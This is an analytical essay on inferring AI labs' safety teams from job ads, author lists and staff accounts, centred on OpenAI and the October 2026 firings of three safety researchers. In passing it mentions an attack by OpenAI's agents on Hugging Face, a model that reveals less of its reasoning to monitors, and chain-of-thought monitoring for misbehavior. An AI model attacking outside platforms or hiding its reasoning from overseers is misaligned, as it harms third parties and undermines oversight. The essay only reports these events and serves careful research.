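Suppose a lab hires one salesperson and one safety researcher every month. If each sales ad stays up for one month and each safety ad for six, the careers page will usually have six safety ads for every sales ad, even though the lab is hiring equal numbers of both.

The result also depends on how safety is defined. OpenAI's list of 21 September had 12 jobs under Safety Systems and 3 under Alignment, together 1.8% of the 817 jobs. Another 15 were under Trust & Safety, which deals largely with users and abuse of the products. Adding them doubles the share to 3.7%. But two of those 15 are support specialists for advertising, whom few people would count as AI safety staff. Neither total includes the data scientist for Preparedness.

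### A team without ads

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, used an AI coding tool to sort the vacancies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It reported that OpenAI's Alignment team "exists but isn't publicly hiring", and that the company's safety hiring was for traditional security jobs. The author saw this as consistent with OpenAI's closure of two earlier teams in 2024, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October.

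The observation may have been correct, but there are other explanations. OpenAI listed only seven research jobs in total for ten named teams, and the author suggests that the teams might have been full or hiring through private channels. The author preferred a third explanation, that OpenAI had moved on from research to products. Alignment could also have been recruiting from other teams in the company, or under a general title such as "Research Scientist".

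Even on the article's own numbers, the lack of an ad is weak evidence that the company was winding a team down. There were seven ads for ten teams, so at least three teams had no ad, and more if any team had several. A healthy research team at OpenAI therefore had perhaps a 50% chance of having no ad. If a team being wound down would have no ad 90% of the time, a reader who had put the chance of a wind-down at 30% should raise it to about 44%. The closures of 2024 might justify starting higher than 30%, but they happened to other teams and are little help in explaining why this one had no ads.

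The article's classification is also questionable. The author wrote that only Google DeepMind had hardware openings, yet expected OpenAI to launch a device because it was hiring camera engineers. The article put go-to-market jobs at about 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above the figures in Denain and Hutcheson's study. It also counted seven research jobs at OpenAI, while the study's percentages imply about 50. Hiring may have changed between the two counts, but different categories more likely explain gaps this large. The article is undated, but its references to a recent holiday and to events of 2025 suggest it was written around the turn of the year. If so, OpenAI was then advertising for a Head of Preparedness, which is not a traditional security job.

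Later ads made the finding out of date. OpenAI had posted the Alignment Oversight job by 12 May 2026. In June it was also advertising *Researcher, Alignment Science* and the more general *Researcher, Alignment*, and the September list included three Alignment jobs. These ads show that a gap on a careers page may last only a few months. They do not prove that the team had been healthy all along, since a company can shrink a team and then rebuild it.

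### The Head of Preparedness vacancy

Leadership ads tend to be more informative because each is for one post and usually leads to one hire. On 27 December 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, and Rogelberg (2025) reported the pay as $555,000 a year. OpenAI had probably posted the ad around 19 December, since one job board had a copy on the 20th and another marked it as four days old on the 23rd.

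OpenAI's ad for a *Head of Preparedness* shows that the company wanted to fill the post. It is less clear how long the post had been empty. Aleksander Madry held the title in May 2024, but the ad does not show when he or any successor gave it up. A team can also remain active while its top post is vacant. On 21 January 2026, with the search apparently still going on, OpenAI posted an ad for a *Researcher, Preparedness* at $310,000 to $460,000.

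The new head would have an unusually full remit, as "the directly responsible leader" for tests of dangerous capabilities, threat models and protections against the dangers they identify. The post was in Safety Systems, so its holder probably reported to the head of that department, though the ad does not confirm this. OpenAI described the team as small and expected its leader to work through other parts of the company. The head would also make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". This is an advisory duty, consistent with the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides.

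Altman's post described the job somewhat differently. According to Rogelberg, he said the new head would work to reduce harms involving users' mental health and cybersecurity. The ad gives cybersecurity and biology as examples and mentions mental health only in the list of staff benefits, so a keyword search for "mental health" would seem to confirm Altman's description. He may have had wider plans for the job than the ad reflected, or he may have been describing OpenAI's safety concerns in general.

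The ad later closed to applicants, which could have meant a hire, a cancelled search or a rewritten job. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* confirmed that it was a hire, reporting Altman's announcement of the new head, who moved from Anthropic in February 2026. Even so, the ad describes the job only as it was in December 2025. By mid-August Scandinaro had reportedly moved to a narrower role, and companies have no reason to update a closed ad when the job changes.

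## What paper author lists show

Research papers name people who have already done some of a lab's work, whereas job ads describe work the lab wants someone to do. Authorship matters to a researcher's career, and authors read the list before they publish, so wrong or missing names are fairly rare. Papers also give each author's affiliation, meaning their employer or institution. With enough papers from one lab, an outsider can identify which of its researchers work together, including many whose only public title is "member of technical staff".

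### From papers to groups

The method has six steps:

1. Collect the lab's safety papers over a fixed period, such as the last 18 months. A longer period brings in more papers, but also more people who have since left.
2. Keep the authors whose affiliation is the lab.
3. Remove fellows and outside collaborators who used the lab's name for one project.
4. Read the contribution statements, the notes in which authors explain what each of them did. Someone who ran the experiments belongs in the analysis, while someone who commented on a draft probably doesn't.
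5. Link the people who published together, and look for groups with many links inside and few outside.
6. Compare the groups with a list of teams from another source.

Step 3 needs care because some lab researchers supervise people who work elsewhere. MATS, a training program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, has a mentor page titled *Tomek Korbak*. On it, Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that an ideal project would end with a paper submitted to a major machine-learning conference. Such a paper would list Korbak alongside MATS fellows who were not OpenAI staff.

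For step 6, job ads and biographies can supply team names. OpenAI's undated ad for a *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* places a CoT Monitorability team within Alignment. (CoT means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and monitorability is how well people can use that text to catch misbehavior.) If several OpenAI researchers keep publishing together on this subject, CoT Monitorability is a likely name for their group. A biography from MATS also lists a researcher called Ollie on OpenAI's Alignment team, so a good map of that team should include him if he published during the period.

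### Precision and recall

Two standard measures show how well a group matches a real team:

precision = team members in the group ÷ everyone in the group

recall = team members in the group ÷ everyone on the team

An imaginary interpretability team has six members: Ben, Chloe, Dev, Emma, Farid and Grace. Farid builds internal tools and Grace manages the team, and neither wrote a paper this year. Hana is on the evaluations team but likes interpretability.

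| Paper | Authors at the lab |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| 2 | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Hana |
| 3 | Chloe, Emma, Hana |

If an outsider links everyone who shares at least one paper, the group is Ben, Chloe, Dev, Emma and Hana. Four of these five are on the team, so precision is 80%. The group includes four of the team's six members, so recall is 67%.

Requiring two shared papers lowers precision to 75% and recall to 50%. A stricter rule usually lowers recall but raises precision. Here precision also falls, because the rule drops Emma, who wrote only one paper, and keeps Hana, who wrote two with Chloe. Hana does work with the team, and she counts as an error only because the outsider is trying to reconstruct its formal membership.

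No outsider would have the full list of six to check against. If a company blog post named only Ben, Chloe and Emma, the first group would include all three, so its recall would seem to be 100%. Its precision would seem to be only 60%, because Dev would look like a mistake. Partial lists tend to inflate apparent recall, since the people a company names in public are often the ones who publish.

### The IAPS count of 2024

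Finding the papers is harder than it sounds. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They wanted to identify kinds of safety research that the companies were neglecting and others might fund, so they counted papers and did not try to map teams. But they published their data and code, so their study is a good test of step 1.

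Delaney and colleagues looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if the company had published it on its website or if the first author gave the company as an affiliation. They went through the websites by hand and wrote a program to search arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, for titles containing certain safety terms. Then they read the titles and abstracts, and sometimes the whole paper, to decide which papers were relevant.

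The final dataset had 80 papers in nine approaches. Enhancing human feedback, which covers ways to train models on people's judgments, had 31. Interpretability had 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9, and the other five approaches had 11 in total. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on two further approaches, multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted AI systems. These results describe the companies as they were in 2024. By July 2026, Google DeepMind was advertising for researchers in agent control.

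The IAPS web page for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still gives the study's original count of 61 papers in eight approaches. Delaney and colleagues later found that a fault in their code had wrongly excluded some arXiv papers, and they finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024. The correction added 19 papers, or 31%, and reduced the number of approaches without any papers from three to two.

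The interpretability section of the corrected version gives a count of 19 papers, but the text below credits Anthropic with "12 out of the 17 papers in this category". The 17 probably comes from an earlier count, so anyone who wants Anthropic's share would need to recount it from the published dataset.

### Half of one team's output

Some errors remained after the correction. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, linked to the study on the discussion site LessWrong in October 2024, and Arthur Conmy replied. Conmy knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work well and referred to the team's posts as things "we" had written. He checked the study's automated data file for that work and found that about half of the team's output from the period was missing. He also thought that two of the papers labeled as interpretability belonged in other categories.

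Delaney replied that the labels were not final. A language model had assigned them, and he and his colleagues had since moved both papers to other categories. Conmy listed three papers that the study had missed, along with two research posts on the Alignment Forum. He added two more papers that would count if the study defined interpretability as broadly as it defined enhancing human feedback. Delaney explained that both searches had missed most of these papers because their titles lacked the search terms and the company's website did not link to them.

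Conmy and Delaney also disagreed about what counts as a paper. Conmy considered his team's posts comparable to Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", which the study had included. Delaney had included those because Anthropic's website called them papers, and he preferred to let each company decide. This spares the researcher from judging every blog post, but a company can raise its count by calling more of its posts papers.

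Delaney declined to add the missing papers because doing so would be ad hoc and inconsistent across companies. That is fair in a study that compares companies, since a correction from someone who knows one team's work would raise only that company's count. Someone mapping a single lab doesn't have this problem and should add every paper that a knowledgeable person points out.

Losing half the papers does not mean losing half the people. If each paper has an independent 50% chance of being in the data, the chance that a researcher with *k* papers appears at all is

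1 − 0.5ᵏ

If a title search has a 50% chance of finding each paper, independently of the others, someone with one paper has a 50% chance of appearing in the data, and someone with four has about a 94% chance. The search is therefore most likely to miss new staff and people who publish little. Links between colleagues are easier to lose. If a link requires two shared papers, two colleagues who wrote exactly two together have only a 25% chance of keeping theirs. In practice the chances are not independent. If a group tends to choose titles without the search terms, the whole group can be missing from the data.

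### A larger dataset

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author from one of six American universities or five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The study divides credit for each paper by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the companies' 383 papers come to 255.

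Fractional credit works well for comparing companies because a company with one junior co-author on a paper doesn't get credit for the whole paper. It is less useful for finding teams, which requires individual names. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. This suggests that professors at those six universities would add few false links to a map of a lab, though fellows and nonprofit researchers might still add some.

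Their dataset also has gaps. OpenAlex, the open research database they relied on, had no papers from Anthropic. They filled the gap from company websites and from the IAPS data on Anthropic and OpenAI, so any agreement between the two studies on those companies partly reflects shared data. They excluded system cards and did not collect papers from Meta's website. They also gave each author a single affiliation, so a person who worked at both a company and a university counted for only one. One of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training language models with human feedback, was missing under its usual title, though an earlier version was present.

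The two studies also define Google DeepMind differently. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind for the whole period. Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain, another AI group at Google, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. A Google Brain paper from 2022 could therefore count towards Google DeepMind in one dataset and be absent from the other. Their definitions of safety differ too, since Strauss and colleagues included bias, privacy and the effects of products already in use.

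### How affiliations age

Researchers from several rival labs signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which recommends that developers monitor models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. The first two authors are Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The December 2025 revision lists Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Balesni at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. It also lists another author, Jasmine Wang, at UK AISI.

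Korbak had already moved. A page for his talk, Korbak (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, listed OpenAI as his employer on 30 November, about a week before the revision. His MATS biography lists UK AISI as a previous job. Korbak's profile, *Tomek Korbak*, lists two posts about UK AISI's research program from 1 August 2025, so he probably changed jobs between August and the end of November.

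Balesni and Wang's start dates at OpenAI are less clear, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) confirms that both worked there until OpenAI dismissed them along with Korbak around the start of October 2026. A map of OpenAI based on the paper's affiliations would have wrongly left out all three that September. A month later, the omission would have been correct, but only because OpenAI had since dismissed them.

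The affiliations on Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of thought monitorability* may be correct, since authors often give the employer for whom they did the work, and UK AISI lists the paper among its own research on AI control. An affiliation is good evidence of where someone worked during the research, so its as-of date is usually earlier than the date on the paper. Using it in a current map requires a later source that puts the person at the same company.

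Lists of contributors can go out of date within months. In May 2024 Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* checked the names on a December 2023 OpenAI post announcing a grant program for safety research. Of the ten contributors who weren't administrative or communications staff, only three were still at the company. This turnover is probably much faster than usual, because Transformer chose the post for an article about departures and published it as the leaders of Superalignment were resigning.

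### What papers miss

Some safety research never becomes a paper. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing work on robustness may help attackers, and that publishing other results may help competitors. Sometimes nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper. These obstacles affect some teams much more than others. Interpretability researchers can usually publish without helping attackers much, so a map based on papers will tend to overstate their share of a lab's safety staff.

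Work on product safeguards is particularly hard to see in author lists. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, yet OpenAI alone had 15 open jobs under Trust & Safety on 21 September 2026. People in such jobs may block harmful uses of a model without writing anything for researchers outside the company.

Researchers who publish also do work that author lists don't show. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An outsider who knew only their papers could tell that both were interested in monitoring, but not that both connected OpenAI with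 other organizations.

Labs also publish in forms other than papers. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its record on monitorability in a statement, reproduced by Financial Express, that cited a system card, a set of open-source tests and many posts on its alignment blog. Adding such sources to the collection in step 1 would improve recall, but system cards need separate treatment because a long list of contributors to a model can include people from many departments who never worked together.

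Author lists can omit managers or make them look too prominent. A manager who spends the week hiring people and settling disputes, like Grace in the example, may write no papers. But executives sometimes sign papers to show support. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, among its authors. Their names show that they endorsed the argument, but not that they run a monitoring team.

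Author lists also lag behind hiring because publication takes time. If a project lasts nine months and writing and internal review take another three, someone who starts one on their first day at a lab will not appear in an author list for a year. If Anthropic's fivefold growth in the 21 months to September 2026 was steady and nobody left, about 63% of its staff at the end had been there for less than a year. A safety team that grew at the same pace could have more than twice as many members as appear in its author lists.

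A change in a lab's publishing policy can look like a change in its staff. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that most of the institutions they studied published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have been withholding research for competitive reasons and shifting its efforts towards its Gemini product. The decline was in generative AI research as a whole, so it is weak evidence about safety papers. Still, anyone estimating a team's size from its papers would have to check whether the company had become more secretive.

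### Why papers show who works together

Shared authorship is better evidence of who works together than of who reports to whom, because people become co-authors by working on the same project, whoever their managers are. Hana can write two papers with Chloe while reporting to someone else, and two people who report to Grace may never write a paper together.

People can also keep writing papers together after a reorganization dissolves their team. But the first few papers after the reorganization are weak evidence of this, since they may report work done before it. A project that clearly began afterward would be much better evidence.

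Large author lists weaken the method because they link people who may barely know each other. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* has more than 40 authors, and therefore more than 800 pairs. It links Pachocki to Legg as strongly as a two-person paper links its authors. Keeping only one lab's authors removes the links between companies, but the remaining links can still make separate teams within the lab look like one. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe, Dave Orr and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind all signed this paper.

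One remedy is to give each pair of coauthors a weight of 1/(*n* − 1) for each paper, where *n* is its number of authors, and add up the weights across papers. A pair who wrote a paper alone gets a weight of 1 for it, while a pair on a paper with 41 authors gets 1/40. The weight is the same for a close collaboration and a list of supporters of the same size, so the contribution statement is still worth reading.

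Author order rarely establishes who reports to whom. In many machine-learning papers, the last author is the senior person on the project, but that person may be a mentor at another institution or a colleague with no management duties. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, most of the names, from Elizabeth Barnes to Wojciech Zaremba, are listed alphabetically.

Management can change significantly without changing who writes papers together. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". If his former colleagues had kept writing papers with him, the author lists would have looked the same before and after the team was disbanded.

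## What current and departing staff say in public

When OpenAI disbanded Joshua Achiam's team in February 2026, its members knew long before any author list could have reflected the change. Staff often learn of such changes first, and some talk about their work in interviews, on social media or in open letters after they leave. They can also describe a team's resources and authority, which company documents and job ads cover poorly. But many of those who speak either depend on the company for their pay or have just fallen out with it.

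### Long interviews

Podcast interviews can run for hours, long enough that a host may ask how big the guest's team is and who else works on the problem. Guests tend to answer in passing, so a listener has to work out how the guest could know each answer.

Suppose a safety researcher called Iris records an interview on 3 June and the podcast releases it on 20 July.

| What Iris says | How she knows | What an outsider can record |
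|---|---|---|
| Her team has nine people | She works with them every day | Nine people on 3 June |
| She reports to Jonas | First-hand | Part of a reporting line on 3 June |
| The team will have 15 people by Christmas | She has heard the hiring plan | A plan, with no headcount |
| The policy team has about 40 people | Office talk | A rough figure that needs a second source |
| Senior executives listen to the team | She has been in a few of the meetings | A current employee's opinion |

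The recording date matters at a fast-growing company. If Iris's team grew at the same rate as Anthropic did in the 21 months to September 2026, it would have had a tenth member by the time the interview came out.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from its Superalignment team in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, as summarized in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he added that he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign, and that he had written a memo about what he considered the company's terrible cybersecurity. According to the summary, this is only his side, and OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

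Aschenbrenner knew first-hand what he had signed and written. His missing signature also has some outside support, since Transformer had noted in May 2024 that he did not appear to have signed the letter, though 95% of staff had. He was less able to know whether the memo or the missing signature had anything to do with his dismissal, because other people made that decision.

### Jan Leike and the 20% pledge

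Jan Leike spoke publicly about OpenAI's Superalignment team both while leading it and just after resigning. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the team, which they would lead together. OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The new team would be the company's main effort on the problem.

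Leike resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. The same month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

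Leike's remark about computing power is stronger evidence than his remark about products. A team's leader knows whether it has enough computing power for its experiments, and dozens of colleagues could have contradicted him. The remark about products is a judgment on the whole company, and someone who had lost a long argument over priorities would probably make it even if a neutral observer disagreed. Fortune's report adds some support, though its sources may have been Leike's colleagues. Leike also joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

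A group of senators asked in the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company planned to honor its pledge. Sam Altman replied on X on 1 August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, and said it had promised this in July 2023. By then people were describing the pledge in several different ways.

| Source | 20% of what | For what |
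|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Computing power secured by that date, over four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| Transformer, May 2024 | The company's total computing power | The Superalignment team |
| US Senate, summer 2024 | The company's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Altman, August 2024 | The company's computing resources | Safety efforts across the company |

The differences could be large. Suppose a company had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have to give the effort 200 units over four years, or 50 a year at a steady pace. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by the second year, those 50 would be 5% of its computing. Altman's version would require 200 units that year, but the company could use most of them for filters and monitoring for its products and still keep the promise. An alignment researcher could be short of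 computing power under either version.

The four-year period also makes it harder to say that OpenAI broke the original promise. When Leike left, only about 10 of the 48 months had passed, so OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing power later. But it closed the team that month, so any later computing power would have gone to other people. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either version of the pledge without figures for its total computing power and a definition of safety work.

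### Daniel Kokotajlo's count

Goldman's article of August 2024 gives the numbers behind Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left. He said that about 30 people had been working on issues related to AGI safety and about 16 remained.

Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the risks of future, much more powerful systems, whichever team they belonged to. Goldman points out that OpenAI also had staff working on the safety of its current models, whom Kokotajlo did not count.

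Kokotajlo had quit in April 2024, four months before the interview, so he probably relied on others for the figure of 16 remaining staff. He told Goldman that he still had friends working on AGI safety at the company.

Two lists of names allow a rough check of Kokotajlo's figures, which imply about 14 departures. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and John Schulman. In May, Transformer had named eight people who had left and were known for their concerns about safety. Only Leike and Sutskever are on both lists, so the lists name 16 people in total. The gap is small enough to come from rounding. Kokotajlo may also have left out some of the people listed, such as Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy, or OpenAI may have hired a few replacements. The lists support his account of how many people left but cannot confirm how many stayed.

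A count like this also goes out of date quickly. In May, Transformer listed Collin Burns among the few contributors to the company's safety grant program who had not left. By late August, he was among the departures listed in Goldman's article.

Kokotajlo said that after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, some members moved to other teams where they were allowed to work on similar projects. A count of Superalignment members that August would have been zero, even though some former members were still at OpenAI doing much the same work. Later estimates use different definitions of safety staff, so they aren't directly comparable with his figure of 16.

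Kokotajlo had a public position to defend. The week before, he and another former employee, William Saunders, had written to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, and said the company's objections did not seem to be in good faith. This is a reason for caution about his explanation that people left because they were individually giving up as OpenAI turned towards products. Goldman also notes that Kokotajlo could not speak to the reasons behind all the departures. His count is less open to this problem because it was specific enough for OpenAI to correct. The company's spokesperson instead said that it was proud of its safety record. This is weak evidence for or against the count, since companies rarely discuss how many people work on a subject.

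### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had been unusually outspoken. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished.

The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired all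 three about a week later, in separate meetings held at the same time. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information.

The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and believe that OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns or working with outsiders.

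OpenAI denies this. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its rules on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, and that the use of Signal, which was not an approved app, was not the only reason for the firings.

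Neither side has published enough to settle the motive. Employers often keep even good reasons for a dismissal private and have even more cause to hide bad ones, so OpenAI's silence on the details is weak evidence of its motive. The three researchers know what their managers told them but did not see how the company reached its decision. Balesni has said as much, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

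### What neither side disputes

The argument over motive has produced several facts about OpenAI's structure that both sides appear to accept.

Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He had a reason to stress this, because it supports his defense that talking to METR was his job. But Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI named him to the team working with METR, and the company has not contradicted him. Forlini describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team, so a search for the job title "researcher" might miss her.

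Korbak says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access, and OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. The company told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outside groups could not see its intellectual property, so an outsider can be fairly confident that she had a say in what METR saw. The account does not show whether she made the final decision.

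The three addressed their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express. The Indian Express mentions only the Safety and Security Committee, Hindustan Times only the board, and KJZZ calls the recipients "safety leadership". These accounts are compatible with the Financial Express list, but none of the other three names more than one of the four recipients.

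The addressees are good evidence that all these bodies existed that autumn, since the three had worked at OpenAI until the week before and wanted an answer. There is also a company source for the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was joining its board, and the board's chair said Christiano would strengthen the committee's work. The letter is much weaker evidence of what each body can do, because people send letters to anyone who might help, including groups that can only give advice.

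The letter also offers some evidence of the working structure. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their contacts with outsiders. Balesni had shared a link to Greenblatt's proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, posting it in an internal channel with about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If this is right, a safety researcher could reach the top of the company without going through each manager in between. The letter adds that Balesni checked in with his managers throughout. These claims are part of the researchers' defense, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed them.

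### What happened next

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case within weeks, on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

The lawmakers' letter also says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If accurate, this is valuable evidence about authority, because it shows executives putting a release schedule ahead of a safety concern. But the lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, so their letter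 does not independently confirm it. They did add that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Congress.

All three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But it kept the work narrow. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that METR's first assessment covers a single training run, though METR had proposed a much broader survey. The three researchers criticized the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give outside assessors the same access as employees. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers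 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Staff accounts could also reach the public through outside assessors, but the agreements restrict this. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The assessors must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. A future Apollo report will therefore be fairly reliable about what it includes, but the absence of a complaint will be poor evidence that no employee made one.

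### Who speaks, and on what terms

Current employees usually need their employer's approval for a long interview, and few would use one to attack the company. Their interviews are therefore better evidence of what their team does than of whether it gets what it wants. They speak more freely on social media. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Korbak posted while still at OpenAI that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. These posts show that staff could make at least some criticisms in public before October 2026. After the firings, Zvi found that people still at OpenAI had not commented at all. They may have been afraid, as Korbak says former colleagues told him, or they may not have known enough to take a side.

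Even candid employees often go beyond what they know. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and she guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. The number of signatures was on record, but her percentage implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees, which she could only estimate.

People who leave no longer need approval, but they are not a random sample. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written in June 2024 during an earlier wave of departures, reported that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still in high demand. In a hypothetical safety team of 50 people, 10 are unhappy with the company. Eight of the unhappy ones leave, along with four of the others. Six of the unhappy leavers and one of the contented ones speak to the press.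 The public then hears from seven former members, six of them critical (86%), although only 20% of the team was unhappy.

Legal agreements can bias the sample the other way. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms that month, and Altman said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Transformer reported that Kokotajlo had given up his equity to keep the right to criticize the company. This suggests that he meant what he said, though his count could still be wrong.

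The terms make the silence of other former employees hard to interpret. A polite farewell post from someone who left OpenAI in 2023 might mean that the person was satisfied, or that a large part of their savings depended on not criticizing the company. Even people who are free to criticize may be bound by confidentiality, so they can say that the company neglected safety but can't give the figures that would prove it.

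### Why small details are often safer

The main complaint in a statement is usually the part its author most wants people to believe. Incidental details are often more reliable, because the author gains little by inventing them and colleagues would notice a mistake.

Suppose a former employee says that her company ignored safety and mentions that she reported to Jonas. She might make the complaint 60% of the time if it were fair and 30% of the time if it were not, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 67%. If Jonas was her manager, there might be a 50% chance that she would name him. If he was not, the chance might be 0.5%, and the same reader's confidence would rise from 50% to 99%. (All the percentages are invented.)

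The Journal's article about the firings, for example, gave Glaese's title, vice president of research and safety, only to identify her. The title fits the earlier report that OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, and it shows that the arrangement, or at least the title, was still in use in October. Korbak wrote that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, so that post existed at the start of October. He did not name its holder, so we can't tell from his account whether Saachi Jain still had the job.

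Transformer described Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired along with Aschenbrenner in April 2024, as a Superalignment researcher. But Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* mentions that he had already moved from that team to work on reasoning. Anyone using the firings to measure how fast Superalignment was shrinking should therefore probably count one departure instead of two.

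A detail loses this advantage when it becomes part of the argument. Wang's access to an executive's inbox would normally be a minor fact about how OpenAI recruits, but she says the company gave it as the reason for firing her. It is still fairly safe to accept that she had the access, because OpenAI has said it did not object to her having it. Her account of the unanswered request to the IT department has no such support, and only the company's records could confirm it.

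## What professional profiles and workforce databases show

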